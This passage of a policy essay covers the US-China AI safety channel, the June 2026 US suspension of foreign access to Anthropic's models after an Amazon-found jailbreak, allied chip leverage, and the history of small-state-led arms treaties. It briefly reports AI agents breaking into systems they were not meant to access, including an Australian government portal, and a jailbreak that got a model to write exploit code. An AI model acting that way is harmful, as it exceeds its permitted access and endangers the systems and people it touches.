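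There is plenty of reason for scepticism. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described Xi's visit to Washington as "marked more by pomp than substance". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought that new working groups could stop problems from escalating. Trump had also dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, a view that fits poorly with negotiating safeguards.

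AI agents have already broken into systems they were not supposed to touch, and a warning through the channel could be useful even if both countries keep racing at full speed, so calling the whole process theatre goes too far. The charge fits the Shenzhen understanding better, at least until one of the two militaries changes an order or a weapon because of it. A joint drill with a made-up incident would be an easy way to test the channel, and a refusal to hold one would suggest that the channel is for show.

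The talks have done very little to ease the AI race. They might reduce enmity somewhat, which matters in models of the race, but they don't slow any developer or require more testing. Nothing agreed at the three summits would make it easier for Anthropic to pause alone.

### The part of smaller states

Smaller states had almost no part in this. Switzerland and Peru hosted the 2024 meetings of officials and presidents. In 2026 the rivals met on their own territory, and the two governments proposed the channel and wrote the text that set it up. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Sedensky that the notification mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". Those countries could copy the mechanism, but they did not help to create it.

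China and the United States treat other countries' interest in AI differently. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. The United States has asked the G20, which includes several middle powers, not to govern AI. China may see the partnerships mostly as a way to gain support against Washington, but they at least give smaller states a place to raise AI issues. The November chip restrictions directly affect some of these states because the restrictions cover data centres in other countries.

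Smaller states can also be victims of an incident. An American company's agent got into an Australian government portal, but the channel carries warnings only between Washington and Beijing. Australia, though a close ally of the United States, would need a separate promise of warnings from the American government or the developers.

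## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to frontier models

In June 2026, the same month an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal, the US government cut off Australians and nearly all other non-Americans from Anthropic's two newest models. It also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Both restrictions had ended by 9 July, although Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait longer for the more powerful model. The episode is unusual because the US government used its rivalry with China as a reason to slow down American developers.

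### From Project Glasswing to the shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability it had warned about. The programme, Project Glasswing, lets members use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among the countries.

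President Trump signed an executive order on AI the same day. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reports that he had called off a signing on 21 May, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". The June order invited developers to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release but, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes, expressly disclaimed any authority to require a licence.

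On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested those safeguards before the launch.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone but left its other models running, so the order apparently did not cover the older Mythos Preview that the new foreign partners had just been promised.

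On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Glasswing's international partners were still waiting for Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Quartz (2026) reported in July that the model remained restricted.

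### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to "a small group of trusted partners". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for the limited release and argues that such a process should not become the long-term default. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the government approved all of the roughly 20 organisations that got access. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, after more tests by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

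People disagree about whether OpenAI had a choice. A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes that the government "barred" the release. OpenAI called it a request, but the government made that request two weeks after shutting down a competitor's product by letter.

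In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026). The arrangement is voluntary in law, but given this threat, a developer would be taking a large risk by declining.

### Whether access is an export

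Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce cited two powers in the letter. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, a regulation, applies when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

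Lawyers doubted that either power covered what Anthropic was doing. A customer abroad sends Fable a question and receives an answer, but not the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

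The government's best reply is probably that selling a model's answers partly gives away the technology if a rival can use them to rebuild much of the model's ability, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of copying its models in this way. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that, under the same regulations, a company can give a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program without exporting anything, even though an engineer could laboriously work back from it to the controlled source code. By analogy, the possibility of copying Fable would not make every answer an export.

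The order was also far wider than the danger it cited. The regulation concerns spies in a short list of countries, but the order also applied to Canadians and Belgians. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce for its evidence and asked whether open-weight models could do the same things. The letter's signers, listed in the copy published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), included Jay Obernolte, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the main legal question open.

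### The reasons for the order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. This is limited evidence of motive because the regulation he cited applies only where there is such a risk, so he would have had to mention one whatever the real reason was.

According to Anthropic, the cut-off was triggered by a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If a Chinese model could already do this, blocking foreign access to Fable kept very little from Chinese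 intelligence.

Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down. It says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which supports its case. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risk and had not needed the approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments that export licences require.

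The Trump administration's main motive was most likely worry about what hostile actors, China above all, could do with the new models. It may also have wanted to retaliate against Anthropic, which it had already put on a national security blacklist over military uses of Claude. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had no such dispute and still had to wait, but it might explain why Anthropic was threatened with criminal penalties while OpenAI received a request.

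### Slower releases and safer models

Fable was out of service for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview. Those delays are short, but the race models described earlier wouldn't have predicted any, because in them a developer's system benefits only the developer until somebody wins. A real AI system is a product that a rival's spies can buy or copy, so releasing it may help the other side. A government that fears the rival therefore has a reason to delay a release.

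A government that wanted to win the AI race would have much less reason to slow the work that comes before a release. It could reasonably let developers build as fast as they like and then restrict who uses the results. The June 2026 order did not require Anthropic to stop training, although the company's foreign employees lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for a few days longer.

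Both companies made changes. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to powerful models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, but doesn't list them.

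A leading state caused these changes in safety practice, but it is doubtful that they made anyone much safer. If Anthropic is right, the gap that the new classifier closed had exposed nothing dangerous. The order also restricted access by nationality, although the danger depends on what people do. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have continued using the jailbreak.

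Anthropic argued that the same standard, applied to every company, would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a fair and open process. The June order could impose consequences, which accountability needs, but it had no published duty that a developer could read beforehand and try to meet.

### What the allies could do about it

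Britain had helped to test Fable but still lost access to it. Japan and South Korea also belonged to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to keep chip supplies safe from China, but their citizens were cut off along with other foreigners. The published accounts of the order do not mention any ally being consulted beforehand.

European politicians reacted with alarm, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost a tool they used. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reported similar comments from Canadian and Dutch figures.

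Hardly any of them talked about safety. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised his country for putting safety ahead of building capable AI. If others draw the same lesson, the cut-off will have shifted smaller states' interest from leading on safety towards having their own models.

The known pressure to restore access came mostly from Americans. Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily, members of Congress wrote letters, and a customer went to court. Experts from allied countries were among the more than 100 specialists who joined American colleagues in signing an open letter against the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Allied leaders may also have complained in private at the G7 summit in France, which Lutnick was due to attend. But the commitments Anthropic published when its models came back were about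 working with the US government, and American organisations got Mythos 5 first.

The allies' best argument may be that cut-offs hurt American business. Brookings says the ban undermined Washington's plan to build a lasting alliance around American AI exports. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, accepts that the United States can't promise never to cut off its allies, but thinks it could write clear rules for when it would. Such rules would give foreign customers some warning but no say in the decision.

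### ASML's machines

Some smaller states control things that American developers need. Chatham House gives the example of ASML, the Dutch company that is the world's only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

Lithography prints circuits onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation. They produce this light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser tens of thousands of times a second. The most advanced AI chips depend on these machines, which cost well over €100 million each.

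The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export its machines, but in practice it shares control with Washington. American pressure helped persuade the Dutch to withhold EUV machines from China from 2019. In 2023 they began to require licences for the best of the older type. ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, and the United States claims legal authority over many foreign products that rely on American technology. The Netherlands would therefore struggle to sell machines to China against American wishes, and just as much to withhold them from America's suppliers.

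Suppose the Dutch government wanted to use ASML's exports to make OpenAI and Anthropic accept foreign inspectors before each release. ASML sells chipmaking machines to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to the owners of data centres, who rent them to developers. A Dutch embargo would hit Taiwan first. TSMC's existing machines would keep working, so developers would notice only when new factories failed to open, perhaps a year or more later, and several generations of models would have come out by then. Withholding spare parts and engineers would work faster, but it would also hurt everyone else who needs chips, including the Dutch.

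Such an embargo would badly hurt the Netherlands. ASML sells its EUV machines to a handful of companies, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and would lose those sales. It had already given up business in China, though China still accounted for more than a third of its sales in 2024. The United States could stop the supply of parts from San Diego, impose tariffs, share less intelligence or cut Dutch users off from American AI. A long embargo would also encourage other countries to fund a competitor to ASML.

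The Dutch restrictions on China had a military purpose, and no government is known to have used access to ASML's chipmaking machines to demand safer AI. A threat to block all of ASML's exports over safety testing would be hard to believe, because the harm would far outweigh the benefit of the testing. The Netherlands and other suppliers might do better to jointly ask the United States for warnings about AI incidents, or for notice before a cut-off, in return for continuing to cooperate on controls against China. The United States needs that cooperation and could easily grant either request.

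### Taiwanese chips and Korean memory

Although TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, Taiwan can hardly threaten to stop supplying American companies, because it relies on American weapons and support to deter a Chinese invasion. TSMC's factories in Arizona will also gradually reduce American dependence on the island.

South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. The only other large maker, Micron, is American and couldn't replace them quickly. A Korean embargo would hurt AI companies sooner than a Dutch one, because every new processor needs memory. South Korea would also lose one of its most valuable exports and endanger the alliance that protects it from North Korea. Taiwan and South Korea aren't known to have used their positions to demand safer AI either.

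### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of this kind of leverage depends partly on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie article, sorts possible futures by how fast the best models improve and how far they stay ahead of open or cheap alternatives, a gap it calls the "frontier premium".

In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. A few American companies learn to prevent distillation, export controls hold China back, and the US government rations access to the best systems. Allies might get tiered access, with their government agencies served first and the public last. A country's best protection is to supply something the United States needs. Winter-Levy and colleagues think the June restrictions are an early sign of this world.

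The article describes three other scenarios. In "Tiered Access", progress is slow and the gap is large, so a country has more time to bargain for the better models. In "Transform or Die", progress is fast and the gap is small. Everybody could get a powerful model, and a country would fall behind if its companies and public services changed too slowly. In "Adopt for Advantage", progress is slow and the gap is small, so a government could do well by using cheap models sensibly and would gain little from a national one.

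The world in December 2026 doesn't fit neatly into any of them. Progress is fast and the gap in general ability is small, but tests in July found a much larger gap in hacking, the ability that worried the US government in June. A country might therefore be in "Transform or Die" for office work and "Chokepoint World" for cyber defence.

Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that leverage in the supply chain is useful in almost every scenario. They mean leverage that protects a country's access to AI. Using the same leverage for safety as well would be harder, because a government with one strong source of leverage will probably use it to keep its hospitals and companies supplied with AI.

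### Using other people's models

*The Race Worth Winning* describes building frontier models as a race that middle powers "were never going to win" (Leicht and Ball, 2026; copy hosted by the Foundation for American Innovation). It argues that they can still compete, and even lead, in adapting AI to their governments and economies. The June cut-off exposed the weakness of this strategy. A hospital that has reorganised its work around Fable loses more when access is cut off than one that never adopted the model.

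Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers help the United States beat China and insist on continued access in return. It admits that this access would be hard to secure, since Britain could do little if the United States refused. Such a deal might also make the race more dangerous, because it would commit more countries to an American victory and leave fewer that both sides might trust to mediate.

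Hedging means keeping both an American and a Chinese supplier. Buying from both Anthropic and OpenAI would have helped less than expected in June, because the US government was restricting both companies' newest models. A Chinese open-weight model on a country's own servers is a better backup, since nobody can switch it off from abroad. But the buyer takes on the model's weaknesses, and DeepSeek's safeguards did very badly in CAISI's 2025 tests. China could also stop its companies from publishing the next version. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, observes that American policy now resembles China's, with the state asserting control over the technology.

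Hedging against future cut-offs may also weaken safety norms. If every American restriction sends foreign customers to open models with fewer safeguards, American developers will have a commercial reason to resist further restrictions.

### Building together

A country with its own frontier model would not need permission to use it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, responded to the cut-off by proposing that the EU pool its computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Leicht has also argued for building a frontier model, despite his essay with Ball. In an interview with Reed, he estimated that a frontier project for a group of allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years.

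That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026. The coalition would have to catch up while spending far less, and would probably need Nvidia's chips, which the United States could refuse to sell. The coalition could threaten to hold back ASML's machines in reply, but then it would suffer all the harm of an embargo before it had built a model.

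The EU's existing plans are more modest. On 3 June, nine days before the cut-off, the European Commission proposed measures that aim for about €422 billion of investment over ten years. The money would cover chips, data centres, cloud services and software as well as AI, and the Commission hasn't settled where it would come from. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble". Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, would rather Europe made small, efficient models, and doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points is worth an all-out race.

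National projects such as Japan's Noetra are cheaper and easier to agree on. A national model a year behind the frontier might still run a tax office or translate court papers, and it would keep working through a foreign cut-off. But it couldn't have replaced Mythos 5 for finding flaws before attackers do.

### More runners in the race

Wachter also objects to talk of racing, which she says "plays into the hands" of the people developing the technology. The race models give her some support. Armstrong and colleagues calculated that a race between bitter rivals is more dangerous with five teams than with two, and a coalition of smaller states that built a frontier model would add a team.

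How much harm the coalition's project does depends on how well it goes. When capabilities are public, the leader worries mainly about its closest rival, so a coalition that trails by a year would barely affect anyone's decisions. One that caught up would put new pressure on the leading companies. Unfortunately, unless the coalition catches up, its members will still depend on American models for the most demanding work. The added pressure might still be small, because several American companies are already racing each other as well as China.

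Supporters could reply that a coalition wouldn't need to finish first, because its aim would be a secure supply of AI. It could therefore promise not to release any model until outsiders had tested it. But governments that had spent $500 billion might find that promise hard to keep once their model was finished and a better American one was on sale. Mistral's failing grade for safety also suggests that European developers aren't necessarily careful.

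The same group of countries could also use a much smaller amount of pooled computing power to test other developers' models, without adding another competitor to the AI race. Testing wouldn't have kept Fable switched on in June, but it would have let these countries check for themselves whether Amazon's jailbreak was as harmless as Anthropic said.

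## Earlier weapons treaties led by smaller states

Smaller states have little they can safely threaten the United States with, but they started the push for several well-known weapons treaties. Ireland began the campaign that led to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both superpowers came to want. Canada and Norway led the 1997 ban on landmines, which changed what most armies do, though not those that lay the most mines. Austria, Mexico and others led a 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

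### How norms spread

The best-known account of how such rules catch on is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998). In this account, advocates, or "norm entrepreneurs", first persuade a few governments to adopt a rule. One of them was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found the Red Cross and bring about the first Geneva Convention. If enough governments join, the rule reaches a tipping point. Others then follow because they want to belong, look legitimate and be well thought of, and eventually people stop arguing about the rule.

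Women's suffrage fits this pattern. Twenty states adopted it in the 82 years to 1930, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About 48 more did so in the next 20 years, some without such pressure.

Finnemore and Sikkink found that rules rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted them. It also matters whether those include the "critical states", without which the rule cannot achieve its purpose. Britain and France were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines, while countries that neither made nor used them were not. Rules tend to do better when they are clear rather than complicated, and when they protect innocent people from bodily harm, especially if the link between cause and injury is short.

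The theory is hard to test, because nobody can say in advance when a rule will reach its tipping point, and supporters can blame any failure on a critical state that didn't join. But it would count against the theory if a rule stalled after passing the one-third mark, if governments adopted the rule only when a great power wanted them to, or if they dropped it once it hurt their interests, whatever their peers thought.

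The United States explained why it still needed landmines in South Korea, and Finnemore and Sikkink treat those explanations as evidence of a norm against landmines. But a government can keep offering such explanations without giving up any of its mines.

### Ireland and the spread of the bomb

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and France was about to get them. Frank Aiken, Ireland's minister for external affairs, feared that a small state or a revolutionary group with a bomb could set off a world war. Talks on disarmament were deadlocked, so he suggested a narrower bargain in which countries with nuclear weapons would not supply them to others, and the others would not make them. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* traces this proposal through Irish government papers.

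American diplomats tried to talk him out of it. The State Department called the idea "potentially dangerous" and listed six reasons to oppose it, according to the Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. In a telegram, the department gave its diplomats another reason, which they could not use in public. Washington was arranging to store nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in wartime.

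Aiken withdrew his draft resolution but got a vote on one paragraph, which recognised the danger of nuclear weapons spreading. He told the Irish parliament that it passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions (Oireachtas, *Nuclear Disarmament*, 1959). The Soviet bloc voted for it and Western-aligned countries abstained. In November 1958 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, admitted that the idea had "great appeal" and would be hard to oppose publicly (O'Driscoll, *‘A real bell ringer in international politics’*, 2025).

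Embarrassment kept the Americans from voting against the Irish proposal, but they came round only after John F. Kennedy became president. Aiken had by then won a weaker resolution in 1959 and another in 1960. In October 1961 American diplomats told their NATO allies that they would vote for the Irish text if Ireland accepted some amendments, according to a telegram from the US State Department (1961). The Irish worded the resolution to avoid the question of NATO's shared weapons, and the General Assembly adopted it unanimously that December. It was the first time the two superpowers had voted the same way on arms control at the UN.

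Seven years of negotiation followed, mostly between the major powers, in a committee that the United States and the Soviet Union chaired together. Ireland left the details to them. The Soviet Union badly wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and the United States eventually gave up a plan for a jointly run NATO nuclear fleet. Ireland was the first country to sign the treaty, in July 1968.

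The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably done a lot to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. American security guarantees, and American pressure on allies such as South Korea and Taiwan, account for some of the difference. Inspections also account for some of it, since treaty members without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material.

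Ireland's part is harder to judge. Ireland put the basic bargain in writing while the United States still opposed it, and kept it on the UN's agenda until an American government was interested. The superpowers might well have reached a similar treaty without Aiken, though perhaps later. The treaty mainly restrained countries other than the superpowers, and the United States still stores nuclear weapons in Europe under the kind of arrangement its diplomats were protecting in 1958. Smaller states did persuade a great power to support a norm, but partly by exempting the arrangements it most wanted to keep.

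### The landmine ban

Six campaigning organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments were then discussing mines under the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In May 1996 the members agreed on tighter limits but not a ban. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments meeting in Ottawa to return about a year later to sign a treaty banning mines.

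Norway hosted the final negotiations on the Ottawa Treaty in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds majority to settle disputes. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes. The other countries refused, and the United States did not join. On 3 and 4 December, 122 countries signed the treaty, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

The Mine Ban Treaty requires members to stop using, making, storing and transferring anti-personnel mines immediately. They have four years to destroy existing stockpiles and ten to clear their minefields. The treaty has no standing inspectorate, so researchers from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines collect public evidence instead. The campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes this work as an attempt "by civil society to hold governments accountable". It works fairly well because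 mines leave craters, casualties and unexploded devices that anyone can photograph.

The Mine Ban Treaty clearly changed the conduct of its members, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Its effect on countries that never joined, including the United States, Russia, China and India, is less certain. Open trade in mines between states has almost disappeared, but the United States banned exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, and other exporters had also begun to stop before it. The campaign against mines may deserve more of the credit than the treaty.

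The norm against anti-personnel mines seems to restrain countries outside the treaty most when they have little need for mines. American forces have hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War. But in November 2024 the US decided to send some to Ukraine, and campaigners protested at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine, as has Myanmar in its civil war. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported that the campaign's researchers had also found new use by North Korea and Iran.

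Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest number since 2020. The total is an imperfect measure of how armies behave now. Syria had 1,602 of the casualties, many of them people returning home to old battlefields. Myanmar had 1,891, where both the army and its opponents are still laying mines.

### Five members leave

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five cited the threat from Russia. Ukraine said it was suspending the treaty during the war, which the treaty does not allow. Ukraine could not easily have withdrawn either, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends.

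These departures fit poorly with Finnemore and Sikkink's argument that governments follow norms partly to keep their standing among similar countries. The five states that left are European democracies, and most European democracies support the treaty. They left despite criticism from UN officials and many other members. If the norm had reached the stage at which nobody thinks of breaking it, they would not have considered leaving.

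The Mine Ban Treaty has survived the withdrawal of five countries. It still has 162 members, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently. Norway has stayed, although it borders Russia, as the five countries that left do. Those five followed the legal procedure and gave reasons, as governments do when they still recognise a norm. The treaty required fairly little of armies that did not expect an invasion, and some countries left when they began to expect one.

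### The nuclear ban

Austria, Mexico and other states modelled a campaign against nuclear weapons on the one against landmines. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, and Austria then called for a ban. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to negotiate one. The Assembly decides by majority vote, so the nuclear powers could not block the decision. They and nearly all of NATO stayed away from the negotiations.

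In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It forbids members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another country station them on their territory. It came into force in January 2021 and now has more than 70 members, none of which has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO. Sweden voted for the treaty but later declined to sign it.

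The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the clearest evidence against Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third rule. More than a third of states had joined it by the end of 2022, yet no nuclear-armed state has changed its arsenal as a result, and China has been enlarging its own. Finnemore and Sikkink could reply that the nuclear powers are the critical states. That is true, but it makes the one-third figure of little use to anyone planning a treaty.

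Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons can point out that it is only nine years old, and that women took most of a century to win the vote. They also note that in 2020 the US government urged countries that had ratified the treaty to withdraw, an odd request if the treaty were meaningless, so it may fear the stigma. But nuclear weapons matter far more to the governments that hold them than mines did to Finland, and a worsening threat was enough to make Finland leave the mine ban treaty.

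### What carried or stopped each treaty

| Condition | Non-proliferation, 1968 | Landmine ban, 1997 | Nuclear ban, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power interest | Both superpowers wanted fewer nuclear states | The United States, Russia and China stayed out | All nine nuclear-armed states stayed out |
| Military value of what members give up | High for a few countries, low for most | Modest until Russia invaded Ukraine | Nothing for current members, very high for the nuclear powers |
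| Verification | Inspectors check nuclear material | Campaigners gather physical evidence | Existing inspections cover members, but nobody has tested a system for complete disarmament |
| Visible victims | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Thousands every year, mostly civilians | Survivors of the 1945 bombs and of nuclear tests |
| Forum | UN votes, then a committee chaired by the superpowers | Talks outside the consensus forum | UN talks under majority rule |

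Great-power interest was the main reason the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded, and the lack of it was the main obstacle to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The landmine ban could work without great-power support because a country that clears its own minefields protects its own farmers even if Russia never signs, whereas a country with no nuclear weapons gains much less from promising not to have any.

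Frontier AI is closer to nuclear weapons on this point. About 65 countries, a third of the world's total, could sign a treaty against training dangerous models, and every frontier developer could still carry on as before. The critical states are the United States and China. Leaving a forum that requires consensus, which is also an option for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, would produce a stronger text but would not get either country to join.

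AI also has great military value. American forces have already used Claude in operations, and both governments expect AI to make them richer as well as stronger. Most armies lost much less by giving up mines than these governments would by giving up AI.

Victims of frontier AI are also harder to show than victims of weapons. OpenAI's agents have broken into other people's systems, but a photograph of a government portal is of little use to campaigners. The catastrophes that worry safety researchers have not happened. A serious accident could quickly make victims easier to show, although the chain of events from a skipped test to the people harmed may be long and disputed.

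The most promising condition is a shared interest in keeping dangerous abilities from third parties. A smaller state could copy Aiken and draft a narrow bargain, such as a promise by the American and Chinese governments to stop their companies publishing the weights of models that could help someone make a biological weapon. But this would mostly restrict Chinese developers, because the leading American ones already keep their best weights private. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues draw the same lesson for AI, that a rival will think an agreement unfair if it locks in the other side's lead. China would probably want something in return, such as limits on how American companies use their unreleased models.

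### Where the nuclear analogy misleads

Many researchers think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. States built the bomb for war, while companies build AI mainly to sell it, and the same model may help a student, a hospital and a hacker. Hatz lists other differences, including the speed of progress and the lack of any agreement about AI's danger like the one about nuclear weapons that followed Hiroshima.

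Smaller states seeking an AI treaty may have less time than Aiken had. Ten years passed between his first proposal in 1958 and the nuclear treaty in 1968, but the bomb remained much the same kind of weapon throughout. A treaty that defined a dangerous AI model by its size or test scores might be out of date before enough countries had ratified it.

The researchers whom Hatz reviews disagree about how feasible it is to verify AI agreements. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to find. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring chips, because they are physical and come from few suppliers. They accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. Baker is more hopeful. He thinks verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments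 focus on hardware and prepare the methods early.

Counting chips would be useful for an agreement to stop or limit training. An inspector would learn little from it about safety practice, because a careful developer and a careless one may use the same data centre. To find out whether a company had tested its model properly, the inspector would need access to the model and to the company's records. Hickey, also in Hatz's review, argues that verification depends too on telling permitted systems from forbidden ones, which is difficult when one model does both permitted and forbidden work.

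Hatz still defends the comparison, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but not to copy its institutions. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" point out that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules even for material that inspectors can measure.

Because AI is sold commercially, smaller states also have leverage that Aiken lacked. He could not fine the companies that made American warheads or bar them from the Irish market, so he had to persuade the American government. OpenAI and Moonshot want foreign customers, so a government with a large enough market can set rules for what they sell there without waiting for Washington or Beijing to sign an agreement.

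## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A government can use access to its market to influence what foreign companies sell there, but not what a foreign army buys. Smaller states that want people to keep control of weapons have to persuade the governments that own them, and they have tried to at the UN in Geneva since 2014. In 2026 they got the United States, Russia and China to agree on what an autonomous weapon is and to spend two years writing an instrument about such weapons. They did not get a promise that the instrument would be binding, and no army is known to have changed a weapon or an order because of the talks.

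### The consensus rule

The talks take place under the CCW, the 1980 convention whose members earlier failed to agree on a landmine ban. It is a general treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Under its consensus rule, any of the 128 parties can block a proposal.

The rule also covers procedure, which lets one state stop a debate before it starts. Russia did this in March 2022 by refusing to accept the agenda. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

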